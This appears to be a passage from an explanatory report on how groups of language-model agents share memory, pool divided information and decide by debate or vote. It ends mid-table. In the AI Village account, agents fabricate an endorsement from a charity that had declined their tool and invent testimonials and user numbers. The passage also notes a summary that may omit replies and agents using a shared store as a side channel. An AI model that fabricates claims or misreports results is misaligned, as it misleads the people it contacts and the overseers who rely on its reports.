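A version check protects the file but not an agent's beliefs about it. As *CoAgent* (2026) explains, software usually adds new text to the end of an agent's context and leaves earlier text unchanged. If an agent reads that an event will take place in the library, that sentence stays in its context after a colleague moves the event to the park. The agent may then e-mail a hundred guests the old location. The version check can't stop the e-mail, because the agent isn't saving anything to the file. To prevent this mistake, the agent must reread the file just before acting, or the software must notify it of the change.

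If the agent reads an outdated address for the library and writes it into its memory file, every later session starts from the old location.

Memory stores may also contain contradictory entries. In October 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents e-mailed charities about it. One charity, Heifer International, turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus's memory file then contained both its own record of the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of e-mails, Opus went from mentioning the supposed endorsement to claiming that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

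The contradiction was not the only cause. In another set of e-mails, the agents promoted a puzzle game with invented testimonials and user numbers, although no misleading note had prompted them. Tekofsky says the most obvious explanation for Opus's behaviour is "doublethink", but a tendency to exaggerate would produce much the same e-mails. A better memory store could have resolved the contradiction without stopping the agents from exaggerating.

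AI Digest's timeline gives a third version of these events. In its summary of the poverty goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the charities did not respond. Either Heifer replied after the model wrote the summary, or the model left the replies out.

The last problem is lost provenance, meaning that an entry no longer shows who wrote it, when, or on what evidence. A copied claim then looks the same as an independent observation. If the entries had kept their provenance, an agent could have traced every mention of the 93-person list back to o3 and found that no file supported it.

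Computer hardware has precise rules for when one processor's changes become visible to others and in what order. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) argued in March that agents needed similar rules and that nobody had formally defined them. By June, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, had cited a first attempt by Khan, with proofs checked by computer. Such rules can specify which version of a shared memory an agent should see, but they can't determine whether what it says is true.

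### Governed shared memory

Instead of relying on agents to keep their notes in order, a store can enforce rules itself. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe such a store, a service called MemClaw. Each entry has five parts:

*w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*)

Here *a* is the agent that wrote the entry, *c* its content, *s* its scope (who may read it), *t* its place in time, and *p* its provenance. In the researchers' design, a search first finds entries similar in meaning to the query. The service then removes those the searching agent may not read, resolves conflicts between versions, adds the sources and ranks the results. An ordinary semantic search ranks entries by similarity alone.

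The researchers identified four failure modes and tested a remedy for each on 30 May 2026. In the table, "team" means a group of agents that share entries.

| Failure mode | Example | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A customer-service agent reads notes meant for finance | Scope | Searches returned 72 of 164 entries that they should have withheld |
| Stale propagation | One agent updates an address, but another still gets the old one | Controlled propagation | Teammates found a new entry in 117 of 120 searches, and other teams in none of 80 |
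| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences both remain active | Versions | The newer entry replaced the older in all 90 cases where the store accepted both |
| Provenance collapse | A fact has no author, source or date | Provenance | All 50 chains of four entries led back to the right authors |

The list does not include lost updates. One reason may be that MemClaw stores each memory as a separate entry, so agents have fewer occasions to overwrite a shared file.

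The provenance result is the clearest, but it covers only part of the problem because the test program supplied the links between entries and MemClaw only had to preserve them. A real agent might leave out a link or cite the wrong source, and MemClaw would preserve that mistake too.

In a separate test with eight facts, a teammate's first search after the save always found the new entry, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. Saving took longer, with a median of 1.8 seconds, and under heavy load the slowest 1% of saves took over 19 seconds. The short search delay makes it practical to reread an entry before acting, but an agent that doesn't will still rely on the old value in its context.

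The version system detected a contradiction in only 98 of 200 cases in that test, because a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 attempted saves before the store could compare them for contradictions. The filter looks for similar text, and a correction often differs from the original by only a word or two, as in "the event is in the library" and "the event is in the park". Some of the rejections came from repetitive test sentences, so the rejection rate could be lower in normal use. The researchers propose checking for contradictions before filtering out near-duplicates.

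No search in this test returned two active versions of the same fact. This doesn't show that corrections were accepted, because rejecting a correction also leaves only one version, the old one.

The scope test also revealed that an agent without permission to read other teams' entries could still open one if it knew the entry's ID number. The service had identified the agent correctly but did not use that information when deciding whether to grant access. The developers fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests.

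The 44% leak rate in the table is hard to reconcile with the 80 searches by other teams that found nothing, and the repeat test did not include searches. Weak access limits are more than a privacy problem, because agents can use any shared store as an unplanned communication channel, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

Margalit and colleagues built both MemClaw and the program that tested it, and they acknowledge that an independent replication would carry more weight. They reported the faults prominently, and they published their test program and records so that others can repeat the tests. But they did not compare MemClaw with another store or with no shared store at all. The test program also sent prepared requests instead of using working agents, so the results don't show whether a group would make better decisions with MemClaw.

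It might have partly helped in the Village. Provenance would have shown that the mailing list came from o3, if an agent had looked. But the rule that newer entries replace older ones could have made the Heifer case worse if Sonnet's false claim had arrived after Opus recorded the rejection.

*GateMem* (2026), a broader test of shared memory published in June, examines stores that serve several people with different roles. It measures whether the memory is useful, enforces limits on access, and deletes what it should. Its baseline study found that current designs are brittle in realistic shared use, even those that do well on ordinary recall tests. This supports Margalit and colleagues' diagnosis that recall alone is not enough, but it is not evidence that their remedy works.

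## Agents that each hold part of the facts

The agents in the AI Village lost facts between sessions. A group can also fail when every fact it needs is in some agent's context window, because the agents don't combine what they know. To study this, researchers take a problem that one agent can solve and give each agent in a group only part of the information.

### The collaboration tax

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested pairs of agents on six-by-six mazes. Each agent's map hid about half of the cells, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. Of the 32 models, about half solved nearly every maze alone, and almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

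In August 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this comparison to 32 tasks. They call the loss from working as a pair, measured against the solo baseline, the collaboration tax:

tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair).

The pair is two copies of the same model, each with half the problem. Both scores are averages between 0 and 1. If an agent scores 0.95 alone and the pair scores 0.60, the tax is 0.35, or 37% of the solo score.

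The researchers tested 11 models and ran each one 50 times per task, both alone and in pairs. The agents in a pair knew they had different halves of the problem and could exchange messages until one ended the task or each had taken 50 turns. In a further control, a single agent received both halves unmerged.

| Type of task | Example | One agent, whole problem | One agent, two halves | Pair | Average loss |
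|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Finding a route through one-way streets | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | Answering questions about a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraints | Scheduling meetings across time zones | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The last column is the average of the losses for each model and task, each calculated as a share of the solo score, so it differs slightly from a share calculated from the other columns.

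A single agent given both halves of the problem did almost as well as one given the undivided problem, so merging the halves is not hard in itself. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appears only when two agents have to merge them by talking to each other.

All 11 models had their largest losses on spatial tasks and their smallest on constraint tasks. One reason may be that a single wrong step ruins the rest of a route, while a wrong answer about one relative leaves the other answers about the family intact. This can't be the whole explanation, because one bad assignment can also upset the rest of a schedule in the constraint tasks, where losses were smallest.

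More capable models lost less when paired. The weakest lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair. On constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the single agent. GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.58 alone, so for weak models the loss probably reflects trouble with the puzzle itself as well as with coordination.

### Four steps that pairs skip

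Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed runs in its own words, grouped the descriptions, and arrived at four steps that successful pairs usually take:

1. **Grounding.** Every claim comes from something that one of the agents can see. In a street-map task, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on its map. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but not the walls, and the pair planned its route around walls that didn't exist.
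2. **Querying.** At least one agent asks the other for a specific fact. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing their own clues and never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 entries right.
3. **Integration.** Before anyone proposes an answer, an agent writes out the facts from both halves. In a maze, one DeepSeek agent suggested a first move, the other agreed, and they ended the task after four messages without a route.
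4. **Re-derivation.** The agent that receives an answer works through it again before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, proposed a route through that cell, and ended the task in the same message. Its partner had no chance to object.

A judge model then checked every run for the four steps. Failed pairs skipped each step more often than successful pairs did. Of the failed pairs, 67% skipped at least two steps and 13% skipped none. Four human experts relabelled 100 of the runs. The judge agreed well with the experts' majority label on the first three steps (kappa between 0.67 and 0.73) and less well on re-derivation (0.51).

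The labels can't show that skipping a step causes failure, because a pair may stop asking questions when it is already failing. Sun and colleagues therefore added four rules to the agents' prompt. An agent had to give the source of every number, ask a specific question in its second message, write a combined summary before proposing an answer, and wait for its partner to redo the work before ending the task. The rules recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 52%.

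The prompt recovered only 10% of the tax without the rule on re-derivation, but 36% without the rule on integration, nearly as much as with the full set. This is surprising because integration had been the best predictor of the tax among the four steps. Perhaps pairs that are doing well tend to write summaries, or perhaps the other three rules already led the agents to combine their facts, but the intervals are too wide to decide between these explanations.

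The 38% figure is uncertain. It corresponds to a gain of 0.079 in the average score, but a second comparison in the same paper, covering 31 tasks, shows less than half that gain, from 0.402 to 0.439. The rules also made the conversations 43% longer in characters, although the number of turns fell. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, as it may have in ChatDev's revision loop.

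### The first message

In the maze study, many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The coordinates of the start and of the goal were each the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mix-up.

Whether this happened often depended on the opening message. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting point and asking for the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained what the symbols on the map meant but not how it would refer to positions. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's looser style when it went second.

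Davidson and colleagues used this to help weaker models. They had o3 write only the first message, then had a weaker model take over. This substantially raised the weak pair's score, although o3 had seen only half of the map. Bringing in o3 later helped two weak agents less the longer they had already talked.

The advice to let the stronger model start may not apply beyond mazes. Sun and colleagues paired the weak GPT-4.1 nano with three stronger models and tried both orders. Averaged over all tasks, the order changed a pair's score by at most 0.05. That largest difference came with GPT-5, where the pair scored 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano started and 0.71 when GPT-5 did. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A strong partner therefore makes up for much of a weak model's poor performance, but the pair still does worse than two strong models.

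### How much an agent should send

Longer messages are not always better. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (October 2026) ran a version of the maze task in which agents took turns over four rounds. When each agent received its partner's entire response, including the reasoning, pairs of GPT-4.1 mini and pairs of GPT-5.4 nano solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% when it had the full map. The researchers suggest that long or noisy messages are difficult to use.

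An agent could instead send only the move it prefers, but then its partner can't tell how strong the evidence is. Shi and colleagues show why this matters with a small mathematical model. In an example adapted from that model, Alice has two facts about a yes-or-no question and Bob has one.

1. Alice's first fact makes "yes" 70% likely.
2. Bob's fact would change this to either 85% or 55%. Here it is 55%.
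3. If Bob reports 55%, Alice can work out what his fact must be. Her second fact matters only in light of his, and it now lowers the probability to 45%. The pair answers "no", as an agent with all three facts would.
4. If Bob may say only "yes" or "no", he says "yes" at 55% just as he would at 85%. Alice learns nothing from him and stays with "yes".

With these numbers, ideal reasoners who exchange only "yes" and "no" differ from a reasoner with all the facts in a quarter of cases.

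Probabilities help only if they are well calibrated. Language models may be too confident or may shift their estimates towards whatever the last speaker said. For three of the four models in the maze test, stated probabilities were no more useful than moves alone. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each probability using the partner's previous message. After four rounds, pairs with the correction solved at least twice as many mazes as pairs without it.

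Part of this gain had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced an agent's estimate with even odds of down and right whenever the agent favoured up or left. This rule did about as well as the trained program for GPT-5.4 nano, but the trained program did better for GPT-5 after several rounds, which is some evidence that the GPT-5 agents used the actual probabilities.

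### Groups of up to 100 agents

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data among groups of 2 to 100 agents and gave them 30 computing tasks. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, an agent may need data from all the others. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and the researchers told them in each prompt that no single agent had enough information. Liu and colleagues ran 1,620 experiments with three open-weight models, but tested each combination only once.

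The table compares groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents with one agent that had all the data.

| Number of agents | Simplest tasks: one agent | Simplest tasks: group | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's job became harder too. With 100 agents' worth of data, it solved only a tenth of the hardest tasks, so the group's score of zero is weak evidence about coordination. The comparison for two agents is more informative because the single agent usually succeeded. Groups of two averaged about 62% across the three difficulty levels in this comparison, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 34.4% for the same model and group size, so the size of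 the loss is uncertain. Both figures are well below the single agent's 89%.

According to Liu and colleagues, agents exchange information competently but can't combine it into a correct answer. The claim that they exchange it competently has good support. For instance, to find the largest number, the agents sent their results to Agent 0, which was efficient and which nobody had told them to do.

The second half describes only some of the failures. Liu and colleagues classified 301 runs, and a run could show more than one problem. In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case submitting 619 instead of 620. In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers. The most common problem, in 112 runs, was that an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others, so it never had all the data to combine. One agent stopped after contacting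 28 out of 100.

Large groups also communicated less per pair of agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent each partner an average of 2.8 messages in groups of two and 0.14 in groups of 100. On the hardest tasks, no run in which one agent acted as a hub and collected all the data succeeded, compared with a third of the runs without a hub. A hub has to process all the data itself, which dividing the data was meant to avoid. But hubs may also be more common in larger groups, which fail more often anyway.

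DeepSeek agents did worst with shared files, succeeding in 31.5% of cases, compared with 40.4% with broadcasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in reasoning about shared state. Another cause could be that agents overwrote each other's updates, because the file store had no version check.

### Hidden profiles

The agents in the experiments with mazes and divided data knew, or could easily see, that their information was incomplete. Members of a group making an ordinary decision may not realise that they know something the others don't. A hidden profile is a decision in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option, while the facts individual members hold favour the right one.

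Suppose four agents choose between two options, and every merit counts equally. All four know the same three merits of option A. Option B has four merits, but each agent knows a different one.

| | Merits of A | Merits of B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent knows | 3 | 1 | A |
| What the group knows | 3 | 4 | B |

All four agents start by preferring A, so the group seems to agree before it has discussed anything. B wins only if all four of its merits come up. If each agent has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, the group hears a particular merit of A 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) and a particular merit of B 50% of the time. It hears all four merits of B only 6% of the time. The 50% is illustrative, but a fact that four agents know has more chances to come up than a fact that only one knows. Once several agents have said they prefer A, an agent may also see little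 reason to bring up a single point in favour of B.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles of this kind, in 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed two options and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models, although a single agent with all the facts chose it nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so even after discussion, the other models performed close to chance or below it.

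The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985 to study human groups. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Five come from studies of people, the researchers wrote three, and GPT-4.1 generated the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

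In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter with volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by road.

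This task is harder than counting merits because the private facts matter mainly in combination. For example, a high river is not alarming until someone mentions the dam, so the agent that knows about the river may not report it.

Li and colleagues gave three tasks, including this one, to both people and GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
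|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for the human groups and 31% for the agents. People have the same problem, though it was less severe in this small comparison. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time.

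The three studies seem to disagree about whether better models solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that losses fell steadily as models became more capable, and Anthropic reports that performance rises with intelligence. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups reached 67.1%, while discussion didn't help GPT-5 nano groups. This may be because the pairs in the tax study knew that their information was incomplete, so a capable model could collect the rest. In HiddenBench, the agents first had to suspect that something was missing, which a model that is good at solving problems may not do. The Mythos 5 result suggests that newer models can overcome this, but Anthropic doesn't identify what its groups did differently.

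### Bringing private facts into the discussion

A hidden-profile group may fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because the other agents ignore them. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues had the software add every fact an agent knew to its first message. They also tried adding a secretary agent that summarised the discussion after each round. Finally, they tried a fixed procedure in which each agent twice stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted.

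| Condition (18 tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed procedure | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software reveals every fact | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the agents could all see every fact, they nearly always chose correctly, so they failed mainly at bringing up facts rather than at reasoning about them. Silo-Bench points to a different weakness because its tasks require exact calculation over a lot of data, while a HiddenBench agent only has to weigh about a dozen sentences.

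Asking the agents to share information was less effective than having the software share it. On the three tasks used with people, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, and telling them that they might have different information raised it to 36.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, though with only three tasks this drop may be due to chance.

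Revealing everything works when each agent has a handful of short facts. It doesn't work when the facts fill several context windows, or when messages become so long that they are hard to use, as in the maze test with full responses. The fixed procedure is more practical because each agent selects only a few facts. But the agents in the test had so few facts to choose from that each had a good chance of picking the one that mattered, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure would work if each agent had hundreds.

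Li and colleagues also told some agents to disagree with the others. One such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, presumably because it delayed agreement long enough for more facts to come up. But adding one dissenter reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on these tasks from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's groups were already sharing what they knew, so the dissenter mostly hindered them.

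### Agents that trust a liar

Agents can also accept too much of what others tell them. In a separate Anthropic experiment, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripted programs rather than language models. The scouts covered overlapping parts of the world, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

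Where the scouts' roads overlapped, the listener could compare their reports. If one scout reports fast traffic on a road and two others report a jam, the first is probably wrong. The listener should then also doubt that scout's reports about roads that no one else covers.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged all the scouts' reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The experiment tests only how an agent judges reports, because scripted scouts can't answer questions or respond to an accusation.

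In a hidden profile, the group should listen to the one agent whose evidence goes against the apparent consensus, whereas in the scout experiment the listener should reject the one scout whose reports contradict the others. Making an agent more sceptical in general therefore helps it handle the lying scout but also makes it more likely to dismiss the lone agent with the decisive fact. Making it more trusting has the reverse effect.

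A short calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent sides with a lone dissenter with probability *q*, whatever the circumstances. It is then right with probability *q* in hidden-profile cases and 1 − *q* in cases with a liar. If the two kinds of case are equally common, its overall accuracy is

*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2,

whatever the value of *q*. To do better, the agent has to treat the two cases differently.

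An agent can often decide whether to trust a lone report by asking whether the others were in a position to know. In the hidden profile, the other three agents have no information about B's fourth merit, so their silence is not evidence against it. In the scout experiment, two other scouts have looked at the same road and seen something else. An agent that distinguishes a lack of confirmation from a contradiction can accept the first report and doubt the second. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, which suggests that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

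This distinction fails if a liar lies only about matters that no other agent can observe. The listener then needs to know the source's past record or its motives. Anthropic points out that human institutions such as courts work this way, giving less weight to a witness with an interest in the case but still protecting a lone witness. Agents usually lack such institutions. A newly started agent has no reputation to lose, and the others can track its reliability only if their shared memory records who reported what.

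The hidden-profile results also show a limit to how much groups can gain from judging sources better. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when the software revealed every fact, without any change in how much the agents trusted each other. The facts were revealed before a consensus had formed, so the test doesn't show how the agents would have treated a decisive fact that came up late.

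## Debate against majority vote

Agents that see the same question and the same facts have no private information to share. Their answers can still differ, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may reason well in one run and badly in the next. To make use of these differences, the agents can debate by reading and criticising each other's answers, or software can take a vote and pick the most common answer. Voting uses far fewer tokens, so a debate is justified only if it produces better answers.

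### How a debate works

Most later studies follow a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and explains its reasoning without seeing the other responses.
2. Software gives each agent the others' responses along with its own. If they are too long for the context window, a model summarises them first.
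3. Each agent examines the responses and gives an updated answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
5. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

In one of the test questions, the agents have to find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same. The first venue charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and the second charges $25 per guest with food included. Suppose two agents answer 10, and a third overlooks the food and answers 8. In the next round, the third agent reads the other calculations, notices the missing $5 and changes its answer to 10. The debate has corrected that agent but hasn't changed the group's answer, because a vote on the first answers would also have given 10. It would have changed the result only if two agents had overlooked the food and the third had persuaded them.

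In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate beat a single agent on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy, even when the single agent reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show whether the discussion caused the gain, because the procedure ends with a vote, and voting alone could beat a single agent.

### Why voting helps, and when it doesn't

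Suppose five agents answer a yes-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three agents are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The group is therefore right 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. But if each agent is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting reinforces whichever answer the agents tend to give, so it lowers accuracy on questions where they share a misconception.

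The 84% depends on independence. Suppose that in 60% of cases all five agents effectively copy one answer, perhaps because the same phrase in the question misleads them all, and that they answer independently in the other 40%. The majority is then right in

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.84 ≈ 0.75,

or 75% of cases. Most of the benefit of voting has gone, even though the individual agents are as accurate as before.

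A common way to express this loss is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Ten votes with *r* = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent votes, and a hundred are worth just under 2. However many agents vote, their votes are never worth more than 1/*r* independent votes. The formula measures how much the average vote fluctuates, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right.

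*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports error correlations for small models on business tasks such as checking invoices. The table applies these correlations to five agents that each make mistakes 5% of the time. The last column uses the copying model from the example above.

| Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes out of five | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
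| Fully independent (hypothetical) | 0 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 3.8 | 0.5% |
| One model, with more random sampling | 0.18 | 2.9 | 1.0% |
| One model, without it | 0.42 | 1.9 | 2.2% |

These correlations come from one company's tests and could be higher on harder tasks. Even the lowest makes the majority wrong more than four times as often as it would be if the voters were independent.

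### What discussion adds to the vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They gave groups of five agents seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to medicine, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after a debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
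| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote on first answers did best and used far fewer tokens than debate. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for token use, if an agent writes half of the tokens needed for a single answer, five agents that answer and then debate for two rounds use as many tokens as 35 separate answers, compared with five for the vote.

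However, much of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from one test of 100 random sums, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 percentage points on those six tests. The results are therefore better evidence that debate adds nothing to a vote on such questions than that it usually does harm. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, also scored almost the same with both methods on the two tests where Choi and colleagues tried it.

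To explain this, Choi and colleagues model a debate mathematically. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. It picks its answer at random, and answers with larger weights are proportionally more likely.
2. All the agents start with the same weights, and the right answer has the largest.
3. After each round, an agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Neither the quality of the reasoning nor the truth of the answer makes a difference.
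4. The agents whose responses it reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does.

Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 7 and the wrong one a weight of 3, so its belief in the right answer is 70%. It then reads five responses from agents with the same belief, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each response that gives that answer. On average, 3.5 responses are right and 1.5 are wrong, so the weights become 10.5 and 4.5 and the belief is still 70%. In a particular debate, the belief may rise to 12/15, or 80%, if all five responses are right, or fall to 9/15, or 60%, if only two are. But the gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

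The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4. Discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged, so any improvement in the group's accuracy must come from the vote. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

The model also suggests why a vote after a long debate can be worse than a vote before it. Discussion makes the agents' answers more alike. If five agents that are each right 70% of the time end up always agreeing, their vote is right 70% of the time instead of 84%, although no agent has become less accurate.

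Premise 3 fails when agents can check an answer. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime, and one agent says it isn't because 89 × 97 = 8,633. The others can confirm this by multiplying, and nobody can offer similar support for the wrong answer. The right answer then gains more weight than a wrong one would, so discussion raises the expected belief in it.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much perfect checking could add by using software that had the correct answers and stopped any agent that reached the right one from changing it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a plain majority vote. This overstates the benefit of checking, because an agent that is guessing gets a new chance in every round and keeps a lucky guess. The researchers also tried two rules that don't use the correct answers. Under one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority,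 and under the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but their averages stayed below that of the plain vote.

Premises 2 and 4 fail when agents hold different evidence. In a hidden profile, every agent may start out favouring the wrong option, and a vote then selects it. An agent that knows a decisive fact also has better grounds for its belief than the agents whose messages it reads. But different beliefs alone do not make discussion useful. Choi and colleagues extend their result to agents with different beliefs, where a collective measure of belief stays constant instead. The group improves only if its members respond to the evidence in a message rather than just counting the answer as one more vote.

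### Correct agents that give way

The model describes a neutral exchange, in which agents are no more likely to follow a wrong answer than a right one. Wynn and colleagues found that discussion is often worse than this. They tested ten kinds of three-agent team, made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on common-sense questions, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Two rounds of debate gave lower accuracy than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 pairings of team and test, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but some were large. For example, the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU.

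Of the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Let *a* be the share of agents that are right before a round, *g* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *h* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. The change in average accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*g* − *ah*.

If 75% of the agents start out right, a debate has more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct, so wrong agents have to switch at three times the rate of right ones to keep accuracy level. This imbalance doesn't explain the results by itself, because the accuracy of teams of three GPT-4o mini agents barely changed, while teams of three Mistral agents lost nine points on MMLU. The weaker models were probably also worse at recognising good reasoning.

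Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence of social influence. Some yielding is reasonable, however. Suppose three agents answer a yes-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If two of them contradict the third, the third is right with probability

(0.7 × 0.3²) / (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.3.

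Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and one disagrees with the other two. If all three are equally reliable and better than chance, the lone agent should change its answer. But if it is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, its answer is still correct with probability 0.8, and it should keep it. It should also give less weight to the other two if they tend to make the same mistakes. To respond well, an agent needs to know how reliable and how independent the others are, and debate prompts usually don't include this information.

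Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents less deferential by telling them that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This instruction, which gave the agents no new way to judge who was right, did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

### Teams that dilute their expert

A team can also do worse than its best member without any discussion. If one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right 79% of the time, because the two weaker agents outvote the expert too often. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) is named after this problem.

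Wynn and colleagues' results include several such teams, each with one GPT-4o mini agent and two agents running on weaker models.

| Partners of GPT-4o mini | Test | GPT-4o mini alone | Vote | After debate |
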